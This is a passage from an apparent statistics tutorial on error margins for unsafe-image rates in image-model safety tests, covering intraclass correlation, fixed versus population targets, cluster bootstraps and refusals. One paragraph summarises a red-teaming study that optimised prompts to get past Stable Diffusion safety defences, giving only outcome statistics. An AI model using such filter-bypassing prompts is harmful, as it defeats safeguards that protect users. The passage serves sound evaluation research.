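For the unsafe rate over a wider set of prompts, the balance is different, because extra seeds average out only the seed half. The share of the estimate's variance that comes from the choice of prompts is

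$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/m} = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With an ICC of 0.49, the between-prompt share of the variance is 49% for one seed per prompt, 66% for two, 79% for four and 94% for sixteen. In the running example, almost all the uncertainty about how the result generalizes to other prompts comes from having tested only 256 prompts.

### Seeds in other kinds of test

Psychologists have long used the formula for that share, called the Spearman–Brown formula, to calculate the reliability of an average over several test items. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply it to image seeds, though they study stereotypes rather than safety. For example, a prompt may ask for "a mover helping with relocation" without naming a gender, and they check whether the model draws a man. They scored how far each image leaned towards the stereotype and found a correlation of 0.62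 between the scores from two seeds. For an average over three seeds, the formula gives a reliability of 0.83, which is the figure they report.

Those scores lie on a graded scale, so 0.62 is not quite comparable with an ICC for zeros and ones. But Dai and colleagues also published yes-or-no labels for three images from each of 1,830 prompts. In 667 cases no image showed the stereotype, in 765 all three did, and in 398 one or two did. With three images per prompt the share of mixed prompts is

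$$P(\text{mixed}) = 3\mu(1-\mu)(1-\rho)$$

for any spread of rates, so this calculation needs no beta curve. With 52.5% of the images showing the stereotype and 22% of the prompts mixed, the ICC works out at 0.71. The labels from a second judge, GPT-5.4, give 0.73. That is much stronger clustering than in the safety tests, but Dai and colleagues had used the same three images to pick the prompts, which can distort the figure.

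Unlike image models, text models have a setting called temperature that controls how random their answers are. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, estimated success rates for 100 harmful prompts at several temperatures. The average rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the spread of the per-prompt rates changed a lot. At a temperature of zero, a model should give the same answer every time, so each prompt has a rate of 0 or 1 and the ICC is 1. Raising the temperature lets the same prompt succeed on some attempts and fail on others. An ICC from a text test therefore applies only to the temperature used and cannot be assumed to hold for image seeds.

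Feng and colleagues say that common attacks on language models often have $\alpha$ below 1 and $\beta$ below 2, which implies an ICC above 0.25. However, their attempts can differ in more than the seed, since each attempt can also rewrite the request.

### Prompts chosen because they failed

A tester who wants difficult prompts may generate one image from each candidate and keep only the prompts that came out unsafe. In the beta model one unsafe image turns $\alpha$ into $\alpha+1$, so the kept prompts have

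$$\mu' = \mu + \rho(1-\mu), \qquad \rho' = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+2} = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If Friedrich and colleagues had picked their 256 prompts because an image from each had failed, and had drawn them from a set with an unsafe rate of 15.58% and an ICC of 0.49, the unsafe rate on fresh seeds would have been about 57% and the ICC about 0.33. Their actual rate was close to the full testbench's 16.6%, so it is very unlikely that they picked prompts this way.

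The ICC falls because the selection removes most of the safe prompts, and with them much of the variation between prompts. Keeping only the prompts that came out safe lowers it to exactly the same value. A tester planning a test on unselected prompts should not use an ICC from a selected set, because it will make the planned interval too narrow. The image used to select each prompt also has to be left out of the results, since otherwise every kept prompt starts with one guaranteed failure.

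An older red-teaming study provides an example of such a set. In *Prompting4Debugging*, Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that could get past the safety defences of early Stable Diffusion models. They optimised each prompt on one fixed seed, so a prompt might have worked only with that seed's noise. To check, they tried every successful prompt on ten new seeds. Depending on the defence and the search method, the average prompt gave between 7.3 and 9.8 unsafe images out of 10, so the prompts clearly did not depend on the original seed.

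Chin and colleagues also published the standard deviation of these counts, which is another way to recover the ICC. The variance of a count out of ten is

$$\mathrm{Var}(k) = 10\,\mu(1-\mu)\,(1+9\rho)$$

For the ESD defence, with a mean of 7.42 and a standard deviation of 2.77, this gives an ICC of 0.34. Across all eight combinations of defence and search method, the ICC ranges from 0.18 to 0.37. These values are all below the roughly 0.5 found for the undefended models, as expected for a set without its safe prompts. However, optimisation does more than select prompts, so this comparison is not a clean test of the formula above.

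The IMPLICIT-Bench study better tests how much selection exaggerates the differences between prompts. Dai and colleagues kept a prompt if at least one of two judges found that its three images leaned towards the stereotype on average. They then ran 300 kept and 300 rejected prompts on three new seeds. According to the judge used for this check, 86.6% of the kept prompts had leaned towards the stereotype on the old seeds, but only 61.2% did on the new ones. None of the rejected prompts had leaned that way on the old seeds, but 8.7% did on the new ones. Some of the apparent difference between prompts was therefore due to chance variation between seeds.

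### Where a single beta curve goes wrong

A beta distribution cannot represent a group of prompts that never fail alongside a second group that fails at a moderate rate. Suppose half the prompts never fail and the other half fail 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, where the true ICC was 0.18. Over 16 seeds, 50% of the prompts stay clean and 15% of the images are unsafe. From those two figures, the search returns an ICC of 0.38, about twice the true value. Checking the number of prompts that always fail would hardly help, because the fitted distribution predicts only about one such prompt in 256 and the test would most likely have none.

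This is a realistic danger for safety tests, which often combine harmless prompts with adversarial ones. If the results for the two groups are available separately, the simplest remedy is to fit a separate model to each group.

When the groups are unknown, a tester can fit a mixture of several beta curves. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) do this in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* for language models that attempt the same task several times. They give each curve its own weight, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and fit all the parameters together by maximum likelihood. They choose the number of curves, from one to four, using BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The ICC then follows from the mean and variance of the whole mixture. Even two curves need five parameters, so the fit requires the count for every prompt, not just published summaries.

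Tironi and colleagues tested the method on records with 80 attempts per task. They used five attempts to predict two results. The first was the chance that 60 attempts would all succeed. The second was the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 60. They compared the method with a plug-in estimate, which treats each task's observed share of successes as its true rate. The errors below are averaged over both results.

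| Tasks | Plug-in error (points) | Mixture error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection (30 tasks) | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Competition mathematics, second collection (30 to 53 tasks) | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| Graduate-level questions (3,600 tasks) | 13.65 | 1.42 |

The gain was largest for the 3,600 questions, but extra curves did not contribute to it, because a single beta curve scored best on the criterion in every one of those fits. Five attempts per task may be too few to reveal a second group, so this result is weak evidence that only one group exists.

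With enough attempts, no curve is necessary. If the horizon is no longer than the number of attempts, Tironi and colleagues recommend a direct estimate that averages over all subsets of the observed results. Its error was lower than the mixture's in all six of their comparisons. Someone with 16 seeds per prompt who wants the chance of at least one unsafe image in 4 can compute, for a prompt with $k$ unsafe images,

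$$1 - \binom{16-k}{4}\bigg/\binom{16}{4}$$

and average this over the prompts. A prompt with one unsafe image out of 16 contributes 25%. Predicting what happens over 100 seeds is a job for the beta model or a mixture.

Tironi and colleagues tested the mixture for this purpose only on reasoning tasks, where a success rate near zero may mean something quite different from a near-zero rate of unsafe images on a harmless prompt. The mixture also assumes that attempts are independent once the task's rate is known. This assumption fails, as it does for a single curve, if every prompt uses the same list of seeds and some starting noise tends to produce unsafe images whatever the prompt.

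## Deciding which prompts the interval should speak for

A tester can use the ICC of about 0.49 to replace the published margin of error on the 15.58% failure rate, but first has to decide which prompts the rate should describe. The target is fixed-prompt if the tester wants the failure rate on exactly the 256 prompts in the test, and prompt-population if they want the rate over the wider set those prompts represent. The margins for these two targets differ by a factor of four.

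### A variance for each target

The fixed-prompt target is the average of the per-prompt rates $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the tested prompts. However much these rates differ from one another, they are constants, and a rerun changes only the seeds. So only the within-prompt variance counts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{fixed}}(\hat{p}) = \frac{1}{n^2 m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) \;\approx\; \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{nm}\,(1-\rho)$$

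The prompt-population target is $\mu$, the average rate over the wider set. Its variance is the one that led to the design effect, and both parts count:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{population}}(\hat{p}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{nm} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction in front is the naive variance in both cases. A tester who knows the ICC can therefore get either margin by multiplying the naive one by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ or by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For the running example, with 16 seeds and an ICC of 0.49, the calculation gives:

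| Margin | Multiple of the naive margin | Half-width (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 256 prompts | 0.71 | 0.8 | 14.8% to 16.4% |
| Naive binomial, as published | 1 | 1.11 | 14.5% to 16.7% |
| Prompts like these | 2.89 | 3.2 | 12.4% to 18.8% |

The published margin is too wide for these prompts and too narrow for prompts like them.

The ICC of 0.49 depends on the beta curve, but the 1.11 lies between the two margins regardless. The margins are 0.9 and 2.5 points at an ICC of 0.28, the lowest value that the published figures allow, and 0.5 and 4.0 points at 0.80, the highest.

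Running unlimited seeds on the same 256 prompts would shrink the fixed-prompt margin to zero, but would lower the margin for other prompts only from 3.2 points to 3.1.

In their method section, Friedrich and colleagues define the unsafe rate as a probability over a prompt drawn from a distribution and an image drawn from the model. That is a prompt-population target, so the 3.2-point margin fits their definition. The same model's unsafe rate on all 10,000 prompts in the full testbench was 16.6%, which lies outside the fixed-prompt interval. This doesn't contradict the interval, which covers only the 256 prompts.

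### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions.

In a study summarized by NIST, researchers tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They checked a common formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's summary, this formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, though running each question several times can narrow them. For benchmark accuracy, its intervals are much too wide. Two models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not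 in generalized accuracy, so the choice between the two measures can change the conclusion.

The recipe is right for one of the two targets because it divides by the number of questions. The calculation behind the 1.11 is wrong for both because it divides by the number of images, and there are 16 images per prompt.

One of NIST's comparisons shows that the average score alone doesn't determine the interval's width. A group of the models scored roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. Keller and colleagues used mixed models, which estimate the two kinds of variance together. They found that the results on each table question were more consistent than those on each logic question, but that the table questions differed more from one another. With equal numbers of questions and trials, the table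 task would therefore have the narrower interval for its own questions and the wider one for new questions.

### Error bars from seeds alone

Testers sometimes compute a fixed-prompt interval without saying so. They run the whole test several times with different seeds, get one average per run, and calculate an error bar from the spread of those averages.

Niu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *WISE*, did this for a test of factual knowledge in image models. Their 1,000 prompts describe things indirectly, for example as Einstein's favourite musical instrument, and a judge model scores each image between 0 and 1. To check stability, they ran 11 models with seeds 42 to 46. Qwen-Image averaged 0.5029, with a 95% interval from 0.4972 to 0.5086.

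The published figures are enough to reconstruct that interval. The five seed averages had a standard deviation of 0.0046. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ and multiplying by 2.776 (the factor that replaces 1.96 when there are only five numbers) gives a margin of 0.0057, which matches. But all five averages come from the same 1,000 prompts. If the list contains too many easy prompts, all five averages are too high by the same amount, and their spread does not reflect this error.

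Niu and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation of the prompts' expected scores were 0.25. The choice of 1,000 prompts alone would then contribute a margin of about 0.0155, nearly three times the published one. For these prompts, the evidence supports their conclusion that seed variance does not affect their main comparisons. But running five more seeds would not help determine whether the ranking would hold for a different set of 1,000 prompts.

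Wang gives an extreme example. A model answers 100 true-or-false questions the same way on every run and gets 50 right, so an error bar across reruns has zero width. Yet on a new set of 100 questions, the score would typically change by about five. Wang also warns that the spread of a few run averages is a poor estimate even of the noise between reruns, and that scores for individual questions give a much better one. The WISE figures seem to have this problem. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.0014 for one model and 0.0231 for another, and with five seeds each, it is hard to tell how much of that gap is real.

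Friedrich and colleagues also report an interval of this kind outside the 256-prompt test. They trained five copies of a model on data that was 1.21% unsafe, generated 10,000 images from each copy with each of five seeds, and got an interval of 21.5% to 22.1% from the 25 rates. This interval reflects variation between training runs as well as seeds, but not the choice of prompts, because the testbench stayed the same throughout. If that model's ICC is also near 0.49, the choice of 10,000 prompts contributes a margin of about 0.6 points, twice the reported 0.3.

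### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists argued over this problem decades before anyone tested an image model. Suppose an experimenter times 40 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. A significance test that allows only for differences between people can show that other people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs, but not that people read nouns faster in general, since another 20 of each might reverse the result.

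In 1973 Herbert H. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The experimenter treats the words as fixed, as if they were the whole language, and then draws a conclusion about the language. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the point to a 1964 paper by Coleman. In an image test, prompts take the place of the words and seeds take the place of the readers, so adding seeds does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts.

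In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no true effect and counted how often different tests reported one. In extreme cases, a test that allowed only for variation between people and another that allowed only for variation between words each gave false alarms at ten or more times the intended rate. Tests that allowed for both became very cautious when the words, or the people's responses to the treatment, varied little.

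So generality has a drawback, and a researcher who makes claims only about the words in the experiment has no reason to accept it. The R-bloggers post similarly concedes that treating the stimuli as fixed is not always an error.

### When clustering calls for an adjustment

Economists face the same choice when their data fall into groups such as states. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) take a design-based view, in which the decision depends on how researchers drew the sample and, in a study of some treatment, on how they assigned it. Correlation within the groups does not settle the decision, so they reject the usual advice, which had been to adjust for clustering whenever it makes the standard error noticeably larger. In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) explain that the reason to adjust a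 clustered sample is that the population contains clusters that the sample lacks.

"When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?" uses, as its main example, census records of 2.6 million Americans to estimate how much more people with some college education earn. The standard error is 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. The larger figure is calculated as if the states were a small sample from an infinite population of states, but the data include every state. A method that accounts for this gives 0.0035.

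An image test of a single model has no treatment to assign, so only the sampling matters. Friedrich and colleagues' nine harm categories are like the states. Images from one category may well resemble each other, but all nine categories are in the testbench, so a claim about those nine needs no adjustment for the choice of categories. A claim about the whole testbench does need an adjustment for the choice of prompts, because the 256 prompts are only a small part of it.

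The proportion of the target prompts that the tester has run also matters. Call it $f$. If the tester picked the prompts at random, survey sampling theory gives a formula that connects the two targets:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx (1-f)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{nm}$$

If the test includes every prompt of interest, $f$ is 1 and the first term disappears, leaving the fixed-prompt variance. If the wider set is effectively infinite, $f$ is 0 and the result is the prompt-population variance. For a claim about the 10,000-prompt testbench, the 256 prompts make $f$ about 0.026, and the correction lowers the margin from 3.21 points to 3.17. The correction matters only when a test covers a large part of its target set. If a test used half the testbench, for instance, the correction would halve the first term.

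Abadie and colleagues add that data cannot show whether the sampling was clustered. The ICC of 0.49 shows how much the choice of target matters, a factor of four here, but not which target to choose.

### Prompts that nobody sampled

All of this assumes that the prompts are a random sample from a larger set. The 256 prompts belong to a larger list, the testbench, but no such list exists for the testbench itself. Friedrich and colleagues collected a substantial portion of it from platforms such as civitai.com, where people share image models and prompts, and filled a quota for each harm category. Niu and colleagues gathered candidates from teaching materials, encyclopedias, problem sets and language models, and then had people rewrite or discard them. Neither group selected its prompts at random. One objection is that if no population exists, an interval for it is meaningless.

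Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance*, imagines a study that picks 100 flowers at random in a rainforest to learn about all flowers of that type there. The population is clear because the forest exists and every flower of that type in it could have been picked. A collection of unsafe prompts is not a sample from a clear population like this.

Psychologists raised this objection against Clark too. As Schuurman (2011) summarises the debate, the corrected tests assume that experimenters sample words randomly and independently, but experimenters often match the words in the two conditions instead. Careful matching removes much of the bias. This is a fair defence of an experiment that compares two conditions, but it hardly applies to a single unsafe rate, which has no second condition to match.

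The usual reply is to imagine a population of prompts. NIST's summary calls it a superpopulation, and Wang describes an unobservable population of questions that could have supplied another, equally good set. The idea is most convincing when it refers to a process that someone could repeat, such as collecting prompts again from the same sites with the same quotas and filters. The wide margin then shows how far the rate might move if the collectors started over.

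The interval does not extend to prompts collected by a different process. Friedrich and colleagues note that their mostly adversarial testbench does not reflect typical use. If one in a hundred prompts from ordinary users were adversarial, the model's rates of 18.3% on adversarial prompts and 1.2% on harmless ones would give an overall rate of about 1.4%, far below the interval of 12.4% to 18.8%. Adjusting for clustering cannot correct a difference that large. Even for new prompts collected the same way, the margin of 3.2 points may be too small and is safer to treat as a minimum, because collected prompts often include near copies, which are not independent draws.

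The objection also doesn't apply to a tester who cares only about the fixed list. Software developers rerun regression tests after every change to see whether something has broken, and a list of prompts can do the same job. Friedrich and colleagues used one fixed subsample of 4,000 prompts to follow their models through training. The fixed-prompt margin is right for this purpose, while the wide margin could hide a real change. A two-point rise on the same 256 prompts would stand out against seed noise but fall within a margin of 3.2 points. Wang accepts the fixed target in similar cases, such as a driving test whose questions are public.

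The driving test also shows the weakness of this reading. Just as a learner can memorise the answers, a developer can train a model until it passes on the listed prompts while close variants still fail. A bad result on a fixed list is still informative, because an unsafe image is a real failure whatever population its prompt belongs to. A good result is much weaker evidence, and it gets weaker the longer the developers have worked with the list.

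The most modest option is to report only that 15.6% of images were unsafe on these 256 prompts with this judge. Even that claim needs an interval. *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, a blog post about overgeneralised findings, argues that a pattern may fail to hold even in the situations where researchers observed it. In an image test, new seeds would change the result on the same prompts, and the 0.8 points cover that change.

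Even if a paper states that its interval covers only the tested prompts, most readers will generalise beyond them, because they read safety tests to learn about the model. Friedrich and colleagues themselves draw conclusions about their model's remaining unsafe output in general, rather than its output on 256 prompts. If the paper gives only the narrow margin, readers who generalise will use one that is a quarter of the size it should be. It is better to report both margins and state which prompts each one covers, since both can be calculated from the same table of labels. In the running example, the result would be 15.6%, plus or minus 0.8 points for these 256 prompts and plus or minus 3.2 points for the whole testbench, provided that the 256 were drawn from it at random.

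## Computing the interval from prompt totals and by bootstrap

The 3.2-point margin for prompts like the 256 relied on an ICC from a fitted beta curve, because Friedrich and colleagues published only summaries. A tester with the full table of labels needs neither the curve nor the ICC. For the prompt-population target, the tester needs only the number of unsafe images from each prompt.

### One average per prompt

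Calculate the share of unsafe images in each row of the table, $\bar{y}_i$. Then forget the individual images and treat the $n$ shares as $n$ measurements. The standard error of their average is the usual one:

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar{y}_i-\hat{p})^2$$

This works because the spread of the shares includes both the prompt variation and the seed variation, in the right proportions. For the five prompts worked by hand earlier, with 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 unsafe images out of 4, the method gives the same standard error as the analysis of variance, 19.4 percentage points, with less calculation. Miller recommends it for language models that answer each question several times.

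Statistical software usually offers a "cluster-robust" standard error instead. In Miller's version, which comes from the social sciences, the tester subtracts the overall rate from every label and multiplies the results for every pair of labels in the same cluster, including each label with itself. For an image test with $N = nm$ images, that is

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{l}(y_{ij}-\hat{p})(y_{il}-\hat{p})$$

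The sum over pairs from one prompt is just the square of a single sum, $\left(\sum_j (y_{ij}-\hat{p})\right)^2 = m^2(\bar{y}_i-\hat{p})^2$. The $m^2$ cancels against the one in $N^2$, which leaves

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}(\bar{y}_i-\hat{p})^2$$

When every prompt has the same number of images, the two methods differ only in dividing by $n^2$ or by $n(n-1)$. As in the analysis of variance, $n(n-1)$ is better for small tests, but with 256 prompts the choice changes the interval's width by only 0.2%. Some software applies the correction automatically and some does not, so it is worth checking which divisor is used when there are few prompts.

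Miller's 2024 paper introduced many language-model testers to this formula. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, 1.10 times on RACE-H, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. MGSM is the closest of the three to an image test with repeated seeds because its clusters are all the same size. Its ratio corresponds to an ICC of about 0.28. Miller concluded that Meta's published intervals for its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow on reading tests.

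### Refusals and failed generations

Some prompts end up with fewer images than others, because the model refuses a request or a generation fails. If prompt $i$ has $k_i$ unsafe images out of $m_i$, and $M$ is the total number of images, the unsafe rate is a ratio of two totals that both vary from prompt to prompt. Its standard error is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum k_i}{M}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i}(k_i-\hat{p}\,m_i)^2}$$

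The term in brackets is the number of unsafe images from a prompt minus the number expected at the overall rate. When all the $m_i$ are equal, the formula reduces to the one for row averages.

The harder decision is what a refusal should count as. Suppose the model refused two of the four requests for prompt E, and the two images it did produce were unsafe. The five prompts then support three different results:

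| Treatment of the two refusals | Unsafe rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, weight every image equally | 3 of 18, or 16.7% | 12.8 |
| Leave them out, weight every prompt equally | 25% | 19.4 |
| Count them as safe outcomes | 3 of 20, or 15% | 10.0 |

All three calculations are valid. The top row describes the images the model produced, and the bottom row describes requests. The middle row keeps the riskiest prompt at full weight, even though half of its requests failed. If refusals are concentrated on risky prompts, as a safety filter is meant to ensure, the top row gives those prompts less weight than the middle row does. A prompt that the model refuses on every seed drops out of the first two calculations, so a paper that uses either of them should also report how many prompts were dropped.

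### The 256 prompts without a model

The formula for row averages also shows how much Friedrich and colleagues' summaries reveal about the margin without any beta curve. With $m$ images from every prompt, it can be written in terms of the unsafe counts:

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sum k_i^2 - \left(\sum k_i\right)^2/n}{m^2\,n(n-1)}$$

The published percentages determine everything here except part of $\sum k_i^2$. The subtracted term comes from the total of 638 unsafe images. The 147 clean prompts add nothing to the sum of squares, and the six prompts that always failed add $16^2$ each, or 1,536 in total. Only the contribution of the 103 mixed prompts is uncertain. Together they produced 542 unsafe images, with between 1 and 15 from each prompt.

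The sum of the squared counts is smallest when the images are spread as evenly as possible, with 5 from each of 76 prompts and 6 from each of the other 27. The sum is then 2,872, which gives a standard error of 1.30 points and a margin of 2.5. It is largest when the counts are as uneven as possible, with 1 image from each of 71 prompts, 15 from each of 31 and 6 from the last. The sum is then 7,082, which gives a standard error of 2.05 points and a margin of 4.0.

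These limits, calculated here from the published shares, match the 2.5 and 4.0 points obtained from the lowest and highest possible ICCs. The half-width for the prompt-population target is therefore 2.3 to 3.6 times the published 1.11, whatever the missing data look like. The beta curve gives a reasonable value between the limits, 3.2 points, but 1.11 is too small even at the lower limit.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the 256 row shares divided by 16, the square root of 256. The standard deviation was not published, but it must lie between 20.8 and 32.8 points. Friedrich and colleagues have released generated images and labels to researchers who apply for access, so if the release includes this test, anyone with access could calculate the exact value.

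### When there are few prompts

The factor 1.96 is correct when the standard error is known exactly. A standard error estimated from a few prompts is itself uncertain, so the factor has to be larger. The usual replacement comes from the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of prompts, not the number of images. The factor is 1.97 for 256 prompts, 2.06 for 26 and 2.78 for five.

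A larger factor does not help with another problem, which is that an interval of equal width on both sides can include impossible rates. For the five prompts, 25% plus or minus 2.78 standard errors runs from −29% to 79%. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every candidate rate that is compatible with the observed one, using the standard error that each candidate would imply. With the effective sample size in place of the number of images and the t factor in place of 1.96, it is

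$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}\,\hat{p}+t^2/2}{n_{\text{eff}}+t^2} \;\pm\; \frac{t}{n_{\text{eff}}+t^2}\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})+\frac{t^2}{4}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{SE^2}$$

The interval's centre moves from the observed rate towards 50%, as if the tester had added a few extra observations, half safe and half unsafe. The next table compares the two intervals, both with the t factor. The middle row is for a hypothetical harm category that makes up a tenth of the 256 prompts and has an unsafe rate of 5%. The last two rows use an assumed ICC of 0.49.

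| Test | Symmetric interval | Wilson-type interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prompts, 4 seeds, 25% unsafe | −29% to 79% | 3% to 77% |
| 26 prompts, 16 seeds, 5% unsafe | −1.4% to 11.4% | 1.5% to 15.6% |
| 256 prompts, 16 seeds, 15.58% unsafe | 12.4% to 18.8% | 12.6% to 19.1% |

For the whole test the choice hardly matters. For a single category it changes the upper limit by four points, which is a lot when the rate is only 5%. (If no image is unsafe, the estimated standard error is zero and this method fails too.)

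Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied the same problem for texts when several come from the same person. In simulations, formula-based intervals were accurate only when corrected for both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom. A tester who makes only one of these corrections should therefore not expect 95% of their 95% intervals to contain the true value.

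*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how far coverage falls short for the symmetric interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. The study drew 100 true accuracies at random and, for each one, simulated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, the nominal 95% symmetric interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the questions did no better, but Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to the target at every size.

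They then simulated clustered questions with the beta-binomial model. Their settings imply an average ICC of about 0.6, which is roughly as strong as the clustering in the image tests. Neither the symmetric interval nor its cluster-robust version had the right coverage in small tests. Only a Bayesian method had the right coverage at every size. It draws many combinations of overall accuracy and clustering strength, weights each one by how probable it makes the observed counts, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted accuracies.

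That comparison favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also computed Wilson intervals for clustered data as if every question were independent, and did not try one with an effective sample size. Their result is a good reason to distrust the symmetric interval when a test has a few dozen prompts, but it is not evidence against the Wilson-type interval in the table.

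### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulated repetitions of the test. For the 256 prompts, it works like this:

1. Draw 256 prompts at random from the 256 in the test, with replacement. Some will come up more than once, and about 37% will not come up at all.
2. Take all 16 labels of each drawn prompt, as often as the prompt was drawn, and calculate the unsafe rate.
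3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the resulting rates as the standard error, or the range of their middle 95% as the interval.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses this procedure in a text experiment with 100 prompts and 100 outputs per prompt. It draws 100 prompts 2,000 times, keeping each prompt's outputs together. It reports the estimate from the original data and uses the resamples only to measure that estimate's uncertainty.

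More bootstrap repetitions reduce simulation noise but add no information about prompts. With 2,000 repetitions, that noise alone puts the standard error off by about 1.6%, which is good enough. For example, the prompts in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) come from only three or four sentence templates. The paper resamples templates and then items within them 10,000 times, but three templates can form only ten different resamples, ignoring order. It acknowledges that these intervals rest on very few groups and reports intervals from resampling items alongside them.

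What the tester resamples determines which standard error comes out. Drawing 4,096 single images breaks up the prompts and treats every image as an independent trial, so the result is the naive variance, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(nm)$. Drawing whole prompts gives exactly the cluster-robust variance. Some testers go further and, after drawing a prompt, also draw its seeds with replacement. This may look more thorough, but the variance becomes

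$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i(\bar{y}_i-\hat{p})^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2m}\sum_i\bar{y}_i(1-\bar{y}_i)$$

Seeds cause some of the variation in the row shares, so the left-hand sum already includes seed noise. The right-hand sum adds nearly the same noise again.

The next table gives the margins to expect for 256 prompts with an unsafe rate of 15.58% and an ICC of 0.49.

| What the tester resamples | Margin with 16 seeds (points) | Margin with 2 seeds (points) |
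|---|---|---|
| Single images | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Whole prompts | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Prompts, then seeds within each | 3.3 | 4.1 |

At this ICC the two-stage margin is about 8% too wide with two to four seeds and 3% too wide with 16. When clustering is weak, the margin stays too wide even with many seeds. With an ICC of 0.05 and 16 seeds, it would be 23% too wide.

In Anglin's simulations, the two-stage bootstrap was too conservative when each person had written only a few texts, as the formula suggests, but it was more accurate than resampling whole people when each had written a moderate number. This is probably because resampling whole clusters gives intervals that are slightly too narrow in small samples, and the two-stage bootstrap's double counting widens them. Correcting directly for the number of prompts is safer than relying on two errors to cancel.

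*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses the two-stage bootstrap on 53 groups of test cases. Some cases belong to more than one group, and the paper notes that its method does not fully handle this overlap. Image tests have a similar complication when every prompt uses the same list of seeds, because resampling prompts does not capture any variation due to the choice of seeds.

For the fixed-prompt target, the tester keeps all 256 prompts and resamples only the seeds within each. With $m$ seeds per prompt, the resulting standard error is $\sqrt{(m-1)/m}$ times what it should be, which makes it 3% too small with 16 seeds and 29% too small with two. Multiplying by $\sqrt{m/(m-1)}$ corrects it.

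Accounting for clusters does not always change a conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four language models by their research proposals, using 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling groups instead of individual comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. The correction is much smaller than for the 256 prompts, partly because each group has only six comparisons.

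### Resampling within categories

The bootstrap should resample prompts the same way the tester chose them. If the tester took a fixed number from each harm category, a repetition of the test would use the same numbers, so each resample should too. To build one, the tester draws prompts separately within each category and then combines them. If the tester drew all 256 prompts from one list, the category totals would vary between repetitions, so the resampling should ignore the categories.

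The difference is noticeable for Friedrich and colleagues' testbench. They tested a slightly earlier version of the model on 4,000 randomly chosen prompts and found 609 unsafe images, including 154 from nudity prompts, 129 from violence prompts, 19 from animal-cruelty prompts and 3 from harmless prompts. Each of the ten prompt categories should have about 400 prompts in the sample, so the unsafe rates for these four are roughly 39%, 32%, 5% and 1%.

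Based on all ten counts, differences between categories account for about a tenth of the total variance, or 18% of the variance of a 16-seed row share. Fixing the category totals would remove that part and lower the margin for the 256 prompts from 3.2 points to about 2.9. The paper does not state how the 256 were chosen, so 3.2 is the safer figure.

The bootstrap understates variance most in small categories. Resampling $n_h$ prompts within a category shrinks its variance estimate by a factor of $(n_h-1)/n_h$, so the estimate is about 4% too low with 26 prompts and 50% too low with two.

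### Percentile and studentised intervals

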